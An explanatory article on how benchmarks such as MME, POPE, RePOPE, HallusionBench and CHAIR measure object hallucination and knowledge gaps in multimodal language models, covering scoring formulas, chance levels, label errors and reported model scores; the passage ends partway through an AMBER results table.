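# What Broad Benchmarks Reveal About Hallucination and Knowledge Gaps in Multimodal Language Models

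## How multimodal models are tested

A multimodal language model takes images or video as input alongside text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and interpret medical scans. Researchers measure them mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Four broad suites from 2023, named MME, MMBench, SEED-Bench and MMMU, established the format for such tests. Their questions range from checking whether a photograph contains a certain object to solving university exam problems.

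Multimodal models have two weaknesses that matter most here: they describe things that are not in the picture, and they lack facts that an expert would use to interpret it. How well a score reflects either weakness depends on how the models work and how the benchmark marks their answers.

### From picture to answer

Most of these models have three parts, which Vo (2026) describes in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like in its surroundings. The joining mechanism, often called the connector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence and writes its answer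 one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Video works the same way, with a series of frames in place of a single picture.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, represents images. The model divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, which gives 4,096 patch vectors. It then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 × 16 grid, so 256 vectors represent the whole image and each covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A detail only a few pixels wide can affect the answer only if the averaging preserves it.

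Alibaba's Qwen models have the same layout. The connector in Qwen3-VL is a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL places the resulting vectors in the language model's context like those of any other token. Some recent designs drop the separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes one of them, Gemma 4 12B Unified, which passes blocks of raw pixels through a few simple layers straight into the language model. These designs still write the answer token by token.

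### Why the answer can ignore the picture

That last step has a compact mathematical form, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, put at the core of all such models. The probability of an answer is a product with one factor for each token *w*:

*P*(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ *P*(*w*ₜ | earlier tokens, image, question)

This formula does not require the output to depend on the image. The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of text before it is given any images, so the question and the words already written may make one continuation very likely on their own. To change the answer, the image vectors then have to outweigh this learned tendency.

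*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how text can lead a model to ignore what an image shows. In one example, a model has to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, and the model may write "volleyball" even though the photograph shows the men playing volleyball and the women playing soccer. To measure the influence of the text, the researchers withheld the image and compared the probabilities of the model's preferred word and the correct word. The score is the first probability divided by the sum of both. If the text alone gave volleyball 0.60 and soccer 0.10 (invented figures), the score would be 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. Across 2,839 items, a higher score went with fewer correct completions in all five models.

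When a model kept its wrong, text-based word after receiving the image, they also asked it simple yes/no questions about the picture to check whether it had missed the evidence. Gemma 3 4B was right 92.9% of the time on whether the key activity was present (is anyone playing soccer?) and 87.5% on who was doing what, so it had mostly picked up the relevant evidence. But it correctly rejected the tempting falsehood (are the women playing volleyball?) only 16.1% of the time.

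The correct answer to the first two kinds of question is always yes, and to the last kind always no, so a general tendency to say yes would produce part of the drop. That tendency would not easily explain why the same model scored 59.8% on the last kind in cases where seeing the image had corrected its first guess.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *MME*, the paper behind the first of the four suites, that weak perception easily leads to invented objects. *NoLan* (2026) tested this directly on LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder called CLIP to a language model. On pictures where the full model had invented objects, CLIP by itself could still detect whether the objects were present. Removing the image also changed the full model's word probabilities less in these cases than in cases without hallucination.

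Both explanations are probably right some of the time. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B failed to confirm the key evidence in about a third of its biased cases, which looks like a failure of vision. *ReactBench* (2026) lists further causes from the literature, including objects that often occur together in training data and attention to the image that weakens as an answer gets longer. The practical consequence for benchmarks, as Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, is that answers drawn from the wording of the question and from memorised world knowledge inflate scores.

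### Four ways to get one question wrong

Object hallucination means stating, or agreeing, that something is in an image when it is not. A perception error means misreading something that is there, such as getting a count or length wrong. A knowledge gap is an error the model makes because it lacks a fact or concept, although it read the image correctly. In a reasoning error, the model reads the image correctly and has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion.

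In *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), experts traced a model's wrong answers to their causes, which included gaps in knowledge. In one such case, from computer science, the model identified the double circles in a diagram of an abstract machine but did not interpret them as marking an "accept state", a state in which the machine accepts its input.

An invented example shows how the four can look alike from outside. A chest X-ray carries a scale, on which the heart measures 14 cm across and the chest 30 cm. The question is "Is the heart enlarged? Answer yes or no." A common rule of thumb calls an adult heart enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. Here the ratio is 14/30, or 0.47, so the answer is no. A model could arrive at "yes" by any of these routes:

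- It reports a pacemaker, takes it as a sign of heart disease and answers yes. The film shows no pacemaker (object hallucination).
- It reads the width of the heart as 16 cm, which gives a ratio of 0.53 (perception error).
- It measures both widths correctly but applies a limit of 0.40 (knowledge gap).
- It has both widths and the correct limit, then works out 14/30 as 0.57 (reasoning error).

A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives all four models the same mark. It also gives full marks to a model that ignores the X-ray and answers "no" when asked whether the heart is enlarged, because most hearts are a normal size.

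The labels are not standard, so two "hallucination rates" can measure quite different things. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) divides object hallucination into fabrication, which is the meaning given above, and omission, where the model fails to mention an object that is present. Omission fits better under perception error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also counts wrong attributes as hallucinations, such as a 1 mm tumour reported as 3 mm.

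### Marking free answers before 2023

The older tests let models answer in their own words. In Visual Question Answering, or VQA, a model had to answer an open question about a picture, such as the colour of a cat's eyes. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of how such tests evolved, describe the scoring. Ten people answered each question independently, and a model's answer earned

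min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

In the VQA benchmark, an answer that three or more people gave scored full marks. The second version, VQAv2, had about 1.1 million questions on 204,000 images. Its question–answer pairs were balanced so that a model could gain less from habits such as answering "yes" by default.

The formula allows for disagreement between people, but it still requires a model's answer to match theirs word for word. If a picture shows a bicycle and all ten people wrote "bike", a model that answers "bicycle" scores zero. If two of the ten had written "bicycle", the same answer would earn two thirds. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of words to show how exact matching marks good answers wrong. The problem grew with the new chatbot models, which tend to reply in sentences, while the reference answers in VQAv2 are usually one or two words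 long.

COCO Caption, the other standard test, asked models to describe a picture and compared their descriptions with captions written by people. Its metrics mostly counted shared runs of words, so a synonym did not make the whole answer wrong, but simple word overlap does not distinguish a synonym from a mistake. If the reference is "a man rides a bike", the captions "a man rides a bicycle" and "a man rides a horse" each share four of its five words and three of its four word pairs. Using several reference captions per picture reduces this problem.

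Human judges can tell the difference, but Liu and colleagues object that their ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce with a new group of judges. OwlEval, for example, had only 82 questions and relied on people to rate the replies. The obvious solution was to set the possible answers in advance.

### The four suites

MME used the simplest format, questions that end in "Please answer yes or no." Fu and colleagues had also tried multiple choice and found that the instructions might be too complex for the models of the time. The other three suites still used multiple choice. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended multiple choice to video.

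| Suite | Date | Makers | Questions | Input | Answer format | How an answer is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2023 | Tencent Youtu Lab, Xiamen University | 2,374 in 14 subtasks | Images | Yes or no; two questions per image | Percentage of questions right plus accuracy+, the percentage of images with both questions right |
| MMBench v1.1 | 2023; revised April 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nanyang Technological University and others | 3,217 on 20 abilities | Images | Multiple choice, 2 to 4 options | Correct only if right under every rotation of the options (CircularEval) |
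| SEED-Bench | 2023 | Tencent AI Lab, ARC Lab at Tencent PCG | 19,242 on 12 dimensions | Images and video | Multiple choice, 4 options | The option that the model rates most likely must be the right one |
| MMMU | 2023 | University of Waterloo, Ohio State University and others | 11,550 in 30 subjects | Images | 94% multiple choice, the rest short open answers | Rules extract the answer from the model's text; the score is the percentage right |

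The questions come from very different sources. The MME team wrote its questions by hand, even for images taken from public datasets. Volunteers gathered the MMBench questions, mostly from the Internet. For SEED-Bench, ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated questions from machine-made descriptions of the images and human annotations of the videos, then people chose the correct options and removed faulty questions. About 50 university students compiled the MMMU questions from textbooks, online sources and course material.

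Multiple-choice answers can still need interpretation, since a model may reply with a sentence instead of a letter. MMBench's software first searches the reply for a letter and, if it finds none, has GPT-4 match the text to an option. SEED-Bench computes the probability the model assigns to each option's wording and takes the highest, which avoids interpreting a reply but requires access to those probabilities. In MMMU, if the rules find no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, the software picks an option at random, so unintelligible replies score about as well as random guesses.

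### Chance level, distractors and hidden answers

The chance level of a format is the average score from random guessing, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 25% for questions with four options. It is also 25% for MME's image pairs, because two independent guesses must both be right. Yue and colleagues measured it for MMMU by picking options at random and got 23.9% on the test questions. This is close to the 23.5% expected if 94% of the questions have a one-in-four chance of being guessed correctly and the rest have none.

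The same score reflects less ability on a test with fewer answer options, because blind guesses are right more often. If a model solves a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 60% then implies that the model solved 20% of the questions on a yes/no test, but about 47% on a test with four options.

This arithmetic assumes that the wrong options, called distractors, are equally plausible. In one SEED-Bench question, the model must predict what will happen after a cooking video ends, choosing between stirring, washing, adding or slicing potatoes. All four are plausible in a kitchen. If one option were "paint potatoes", a model could rule it out without the video and guess among the other three, which would raise the chance level to 33%. For this reason, Li and colleagues told the models that wrote the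 questions to make one wrong option very similar to the right one.

The last safeguard is to keep the test answers secret. A benchmark usually has a public part, which developers use to check and adjust their models, and a separate test part for the reported score. MMBench publishes the answers to 40% of its questions. For the other 60%, it releases only the images and questions, and developers submit their model's predictions to a server that returns the score. MMMU divides its questions into 150 for development, 900 for validation and 10,500 for the test. Keeping the answers secret stops developers from tuning a model to them directly, but it doesn't protect against contamination, where the questions or their answers are already in the training data. This is a risk for MMBench because more than 80% of its questions came from the Internet.

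## Yes/no questions about absent objects: MME and POPE

The most direct test for object hallucination is to ask a model whether a picture contains something that is not there. One weakness of this yes/no format is that a model can get every question about a present object right by always answering yes. MME and POPE, both from 2023, deal with this weakness in different ways, which affects how to interpret their scores.

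### Two questions for every image

Fu and colleagues paired each MME image with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. A photograph of three bananas might come with "Are there three bananas in the image?" and "Are there two bananas in the image?"

Ten of the 14 subtasks test perception. Four of these cover basic skills (judging the existence, number, position and colour of objects), five cover recognising film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, and one covers reading text. The other four, which the team calls cognition, test everyday reasoning, arithmetic, translation from Chinese and reading computer code.

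The score for a subtask is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+, the share of images for which the model answers both questions correctly. The maximum is 200 points per subtask, for a total of 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

Accuracy+ is meant to catch models that answer without looking at the image. A model that guesses by coin flip has an expected score of 75, from 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+. A model that always says yes gets one of the two questions right on every image, so it scores 50 + 0 = 50. More generally, a model that says yes with probability *p* whatever the question has an expected accuracy of 50% and an expected accuracy+ of *p*(1 − *p*). Its expected accuracy+ peaks at 25% when *p* is one half and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

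The two percentages also show how a model fails. If its accuracy is *a* and its accuracy+ is *b*, it got exactly one question right on a share 2(*a* − *b*) of the images and neither right on a share 1 − 2*a* + *b*. InstructBLIP, one of the models from 2023, had an accuracy of 53.33% and an accuracy+ of 13.33% on position. It therefore got both questions right on 13% of the images, one right on 80% and neither on 7%. Getting one right usually means giving the same answer twice, so InstructBLIP probably did that on four images out of five. (MME also counts a reply as wrong if it does not begin with yes or no, which can produce the same pattern.)

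### What 30 models scored in 2023

Fu and colleagues tested 30 models. Their results on the four basic skills differ widely:

| Skill | Best accuracy | Best accuracy+ | Models with accuracy+ below the chance level of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 98.33% | 96.67% | 5 of 30 |
| Colour | 95.00% | 90.00% | 8 of 30 |
| Count | 86.67% | 76.67% | 8 of 30 |
| Position | 83.33% | 70.00% | 16 of 30 |

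Position was the weakest skill by any of these measures. Muffin, which tied for first on existence and led on count, scored 66.67 on position, below the score expected from random guessing.

PandaGPT scored 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on count, position and colour. Always answering yes would give exactly these scores, and Fu and colleagues attribute such results to models that agree with whatever object the question mentions. They class this as object hallucination, but a wrong yes can have other causes. In one of their examples, the model's reply indicated that the place in the picture was not an office, but the model still answered yes when asked whether it was one.

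The top scores in the existence ranking are weak evidence of which model was best, because each basic skill is tested with only 30 images and 60 questions. One wrong answer on an otherwise perfect test lowers accuracy by 1/60 (1.67 points) and accuracy+ by 1/30 (3.33 points), for a total of 5 points. Five models tied for first place with 195 points, and the next group scored 190, a difference of one question.

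A gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Suppose a model answers 97% of such questions correctly in the long run and its errors are independent. On a test of 60 questions, it would make no mistakes about 16% of the time, one mistake 30% of the time, two mistakes 27% of the time and three or more 27% of the time. The same model could come first or well down the list, depending on which 30 images were in the test.

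A single subtask can also distort the totals. GPT-4V ranked first on cognition but tenth on perception, partly because it refused to identify people and so scored zero on the celebrity subtask.

### Choosing objects that are tempting to invent

MME's existence subtask contains just 30 questions about absent objects. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) has 1,500 in each of its three versions, which differ in how plausible the absent objects are. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in MSCOCO, a collection in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, all in the form "Is there a chair in the image?"

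The questions about present objects are the same in every version. The absent objects come from one of three rules:

- *Random:* any three of the 80 kinds that the photograph lacks.
- *Popular:* the three most common kinds in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
- *Adversarial:* the three missing kinds that most often appear alongside the objects that are present.

For a photograph of a laptop and a cup on a desk, the random rule might select a giraffe as the absent object, the popular rule a person, and the adversarial rule a keyboard. The popular and adversarial rules are based on the mistakes models made. When Li and colleagues checked image descriptions from four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common object types in MSCOCO.

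POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. Recall is the share of present objects to which it says yes. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%. Random guessing gives 50% on both, and therefore an F1 of 50%. On MME, by contrast, always answering yes scores below random guessing. A model can get an F1 in the high sixties, which may look like a modest success, without using the images, so Li and colleagues also report the share of yes answers, which should be close to 50%.

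| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Share of yes answers, random to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 55% to 69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 55% to 67% |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 95% to 99% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 96% to 99% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 100% to 100% |

The bottom three models say yes almost every time, so the harder rules could not lower their scores much. The effect is clearer in InstructBLIP, which recognised about 94% of the present objects in the random version and 93% in the adversarial one. It wrongly said yes to absent objects 16% of the time under the random rule, 31% under the popular rule and 45% under the adversarial one (calculated from the published figures). Its answers did depend on the pictures, but it was much more likely to say yes to an absent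 object that fitted the scene.

### Does a yes mean that the model sees the object?

Li and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' yes/no answers with their own descriptions of the same pictures. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its descriptions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP also answered yes for all 664 objects in its descriptions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. The no answers are better evidence, because a model that tends to answer yes would do well on the yes comparison anyway. They suggest that when a model answers no about an object, its description usually doesn't mention that object either.

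A yes is harder to interpret. *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports another team's objection that tests like POPE exploit a model's bias in making judgements and do not reflect its actual hallucinations. This objection is clearly right for the three models that almost always answered yes. Their answers show that they agree with the question, but not necessarily that they would mention a non-existent giraffe unprompted.

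The bias toward answering yes weakens another argument for POPE, that its results depend little on wording. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the question in four wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.67 and 68.65. But LLaVA said yes to nearly everything, and a model that does so scores about 66.7 under any wording. A model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

A higher POPE score also does not imply that a model is better at answering questions in general. On another image collection, A-OKVQA, MiniGPT-4 had a higher F1 than LLaVA (72.47 against 66.64) but scored lower on ordinary questions about the pictures (38.69 against 50.51). Software, rather than people, identified the objects for that POPE test. Automatic labeling allows a POPE test to be built from any set of photographs, but it changes the scores. On MSCOCO, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 was 71.37 with human labels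 and 62.70 with automatic ones.

### Wrong labels and a new ranking

Human labels have mistakes too. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives examples from POPE, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. Two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on a label for each question: yes, no or ambiguous.

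Of the questions that POPE labels "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The wrong labels often involved similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the questions labelled "no", 1.7% had the wrong label, typically because the original annotators had overlooked something small, like a person behind glass. Another 4.3% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

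These errors limit what a score on the original test can show. A model that saw every picture perfectly would have an F1 of about 94 if it settled all the ambiguous cases as the original annotators did, and about 86 if it answered no to all of them. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had average F1 scores between 85.7 and 90.1 across the three versions, so all of them were already close to or within that range.

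The errors also rewarded models for saying yes. InternVL2.5-26B, which ranked first on the original labels, said no to only 98 of the 1,500 objects labeled as present. About 140 of those objects were not in the pictures, so the model must have said yes to at least 40 absent objects, and POPE counted those answers as correct.

To make the corrected version, RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions. Several models moved a long way:

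| Model | Yes answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The pattern holds beyond these models. All five models that had said yes more than half the time fell in the ranking, and all six that had said yes less than 45% of the time rose, so the original ranking partly reflected how readily each model said yes. RePOPE isn't neutral either, because yes is the correct answer to only about 43% of its questions. But its labels match the pictures better, so its ranking is more credible.

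Neuhaus and Hein note that with correct labels, many models still get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right. They recommend adding DASH-B, a similar benchmark with more difficult absent objects.

### Same question, edited picture

MME asks two questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A model can sometimes get both right from general knowledge, by saying yes to the likelier statement. This wouldn't work if each pair used the same question with two different pictures, because the model would need to use the pictures to know when to change its answer.

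*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle in 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand. The editors flipped images, reversed the order of frames, and altered objects, colours or printed characters so that the correct answer changed. In one case they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States, but GPT-4V answered from its knowledge of geography and still placed Delaware farthest north.

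Some questions can't be answered without a picture, such as whether two circles are the same size. Others, like the one about Delaware, can be answered from memory, and models also receive these without a picture. In that condition, an uncertain reply counts as correct because the test measures hallucination, not how much a model knows.

HallusionBench reports three kinds of accuracy. The first is the share of all questions answered correctly. Figure accuracy is the share of images on which the model gets every question right, as in MME's accuracy+. Question-pair accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in every version, whether the picture is original, edited or missing. Random guessing scored 45.96%, 18.21% and 15.60% on the three measures. The last figure is below 25%, the chance of guessing two versions correctly, because some questions have more than two versions.

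GPT-4V answered 67.58% of all questions correctly but had a question-pair accuracy of only 31.42%. Claude 3 reached 21.76%, and none of the other 13 models beat random guessing on this measure. LLaVA-1.5, at 9.45%, did worse than chance because it answered yes 27 percentage points too often. Incorrect yes answers made up 76% of its errors. Guan and colleagues suggest that the training data of such models may contain too few examples where the right answer is no.

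GPT-4V answered 79.56% of the easy questions correctly but only 38.37% of those on edited images. Guan and colleagues attributed 46% of its failures to misreading the image, 22% to language, and 32% to a mixture or an unclear cause. The drop on edited images is consistent with the model answering from memory, but this breakdown suggests that memory was not the main cause of its errors. They counted an error as a language error if the model answered correctly for the original image and then gave the same answer for the edited one, or if it gave a definite wrong answer with no image. The 22% figure may be too high, since a model that fails to notice a small edit will also repeat its earlier answer.

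Making such edits by hand is slow. *AutoHallusion* (2024) automates them by adding objects that do not belong in a scene or removing ones that usually appear with the others, so that the picture contradicts what a language model would predict.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) applied the same approach to POPE. It took questions about objects that were in the picture and used an image generator to replace each object with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became no. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered yes 27% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 35%, Gemma 3 12B 50% and LLaVA-1.5 63%. Some of these answers could be correct, because an edit may have left other examples of the object in the picture, such as a second chair or person. This is unlikely to explain why the models differ so much, as all of them were given the same edited pictures.

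Blacking out the object had less effect. When Lan and colleagues covered only the object's own pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B said yes 90% of the time, down from 96% on the intact picture. The shape of the blacked-out area may have given the object away. When a black rectangle hid the outline by also covering the object's immediate surroundings, the rate fell to 74%. The rest of the scene was evidently enough for the model to assume the object was there. On MME, the same rectangle reduced the model's yes answers from 83% to 28%, so MME's questions depended more on the part of the picture they asked about.

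Lan and colleagues also found that deleting three quarters of the image tokens at random lowered the POPE accuracy of two models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5, by only about 3%. With no image at all, accuracy dropped to near chance. POPE therefore requires some vision, but a rough impression of the scene is often enough. The remaining tokens may suffice because each one carries some information about the rest of the image, and a large object can show up in many of them.

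### Scores since 2025

Model developers still report all three tests. *InternVL3.5* (2025) lists results for many open models, and these six are typical. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | POPE (mean F1) | MME (total, out of 2,800) | HallusionBench (mean of the three accuracies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 90.7 | 1,934 | 41.4 |
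| InternVL3-8B | 91.1 | 2,415 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 90.2 | 2,478 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 2,347 | 52.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 87.1 | 2,446 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.2 | 2,045 | 47.2 |

POPE scores are no longer a good measure of how capable a model is. The smallest InternVL3 model scores higher than the 14-billion-parameter version and GLM-4.1V-9B, even though GLM-4.1V-9B is far ahead of it on the other two tests. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because scores of 85 to 91 on the original labels are about what a perfect model might get. Researchers still use POPE to compare techniques for reducing hallucination. *SAKED* (2026) reports the best average F1 among the methods it compares, 84.95, but InternVL3-1B scores higher without any such method. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a larger version of POPE with 27,000 questions from three image collections, and uses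 the RePOPE labels for the MSCOCO part.

MME still separates weak models from strong ones, but it is too small to compare the better models reliably. The highest total in 2023 was WeMM's 2,067, which InternVL3-2B has since passed with 2,221. Four of the subtasks have only 20 images each, so one mistake can lower the total by 7.5 points. The 63-point difference between InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B could come from eight or nine questions.

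HallusionBench has the most room for improvement, but its newer scores need converting before they can be compared with the old ones. Developers now usually report the average of the three accuracies, as *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes. On that scale, random guessing scored 26.6 in 2023. GPT-4V scored 47.7 when people judged its answers and 44.7 when GPT-4 did, so differences of a few points may come from the judging alone. *InternVL3* (2025) reports a score of 59.1 for InternVL3-78B.

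HallusionBench scores still varied among the leading models of late 2025. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* puts its largest model 1.0 point ahead of GPT-5, 3.0 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) still uses HallusionBench, along with POPE, to diagnose hallucination. However, the average hides the most informative part of the result. GPT-4V's average of 47.7 included a question-pair accuracy of only 31.4, and a newer model's average does not show how often the model changes its answer when the picture changes.

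Models can score high on POPE and still invent objects. On a newer set of questions in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5 hallucinated in 14.0% of the cases about whether an object exists and GPT-5.2 in 14.5%. The rates were 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, so neither later version improved much. The yes/no questions were hard enough to cause errors but did little to distinguish the models. Seven GPT and Gemini models hallucinated on 19.9% to 22.2% of them, compared with 28.8% to 44.7% on the benchmark's other format, labelled VQA.

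## Invented details in free descriptions

A model can do well on POPE and still invent objects in free descriptions, partly because a yes/no question names the object in advance. In a free description, the model has to choose every object itself. It may mention a dog when describing a picture of a garden with no dog in it, then correctly answer "no" when asked whether the picture contains one.

### Two tasks, two answers

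To answer the question, the model only has to choose between "yes" and "no" right after processing the picture and the question. In a description, it writes the word "dog" after other words of its own, and those words alone can make "dog" likely, as in the volleyball example. After "a child is playing on the lawn with a", "dog" or "ball" is likely whatever the picture shows.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, measured how often LLaVA-1.5 contradicted its own image descriptions. They generated 500 descriptions, used a second model to list the objects in them, and then asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each object was in the image. It answered no about 10% of the time. Three object detectors, programs that locate objects in images, usually supported the "no" rather than the description.

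This is compatible with the earlier POPE result that models rarely describe objects whose presence they have denied. POPE's questions cover many objects that a model would be unlikely to mention in a description anyway, whereas Sun and colleagues asked only about objects that LLaVA-1.5 had mentioned.

In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a model's description of a living room includes a dining table and a potted plant that aren't there, but the same model denies both when asked. To see which answer to trust, the researchers checked the answers to 100 short questions per model by hand. LLaVA-1.5 was right 94% of the time when it said an object was absent and 97% of the time when it said one was present. Its short answers were less reliable about attributes such as colour (80% for "no" and 82% for "yes") and about relations between objects (77%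 and 74%).

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often LLaVA-1.5 invents objects. If it denies 10% of the objects it has described, and 94% of those denials and 97% of its confirmations are right, then about 12% of the described objects are invented (0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.03). The model would deny more than three quarters of these when asked. The studies used different prompts and few hand-checked questions, so the true share could be quite different, but the estimate suggests that many inventions are not failures of vision.

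Han and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer descriptions that agreed with its own short answers. On AMBER, a test of descriptions from 2023, the share with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. The training used no human labels and no stronger model, so LLaVA-1.5 must already have had much of the information it needed. (The rate alone does not show whether it also described less.)

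Because the two tasks can conflict, progress on one may not carry over to the other. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 models describe 5,000 photographs. Language models then judged which of 80 kinds of object each description presented as being in the picture. The resulting ranking of the 11 models had a correlation of only 0.2 with their POPE ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kaul and colleagues also suggest that one kind of hallucination often increases as the other decreases, but 11 models are too few to establish that.

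LLaVA's scores on two measures moved in opposite directions between versions 1.3 and 1.5. Its F1 on POPE rose from 73.0 to 86.1, while the share of objects mentioned in its descriptions that were actually in the image, averaged over the 80 kinds of object, fell from 79.9% to 69.9%.

### Counting inventions with CHAIR

The usual measure of invented objects in descriptions is older than these models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, one that counts objects and one that counts sentences:

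CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with at least one invented object / all sentences

One of their captions reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph shows the woman and the phone, but no bench. One of the caption's three objects is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. Its only sentence contains an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 1. A second model left out the bench and scored zero on both. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of overlap with human captions, with 0.87 against 0.54.

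CHAIR covers the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO. Software converts the words of a caption to these kinds, for example "player" to "person", and counts an object as present if it appears in either the image labels or the captions people wrote. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people often leave things out of their captions and the labels can be too narrow. The label "dining table", for example, does not cover a coffee table, which a person might call a table.

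In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Current figures are not comparable with these because longer descriptions have more chances to include an invented object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens and calculates CHAIRₛ per description. If 5% of mentioned objects were invented and the errors were independent, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an invention, compared with 64% of descriptions with twenty.

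Word matching also causes errors in long texts. CHAIR can count "toilet seat" as a chair, and it counts people as invented when a description says that a fruit display would appeal to "customers" without saying that any are in the picture. Kaul and colleagues compared the automatic judgments with human ones and estimated that 91% of the hallucinations CHAIR flagged were real. For the language models in *THRONE*, which can take context into account, the figure was 96%.

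### A low score by saying little

CHAIR does not penalise omissions. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could write "A natural scene" for every image, mention one real object in the whole test and get a perfect score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, therefore added a measure of coverage:

Cover = annotated objects that the description mentions / all annotated objects

Suppose annotators had listed five objects in the photograph above: woman, phone, coat, street and car. The caption with the invented bench mentions two of them, so its coverage is 40%. The caption "A woman" would have a perfect CHAIR score but a coverage of only 20%.

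AMBER has 1,004 images with labels for 337 kinds of object, over four times as many as MSCOCO. The labels include backgrounds such as floors, and annotators also listed absent objects that a model might plausibly imagine. These are some of the results from 2023:

| Model | Mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR) | Descriptions with an invention | Annotated objects mentioned (Cover) |
|---|---|---|---|
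| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
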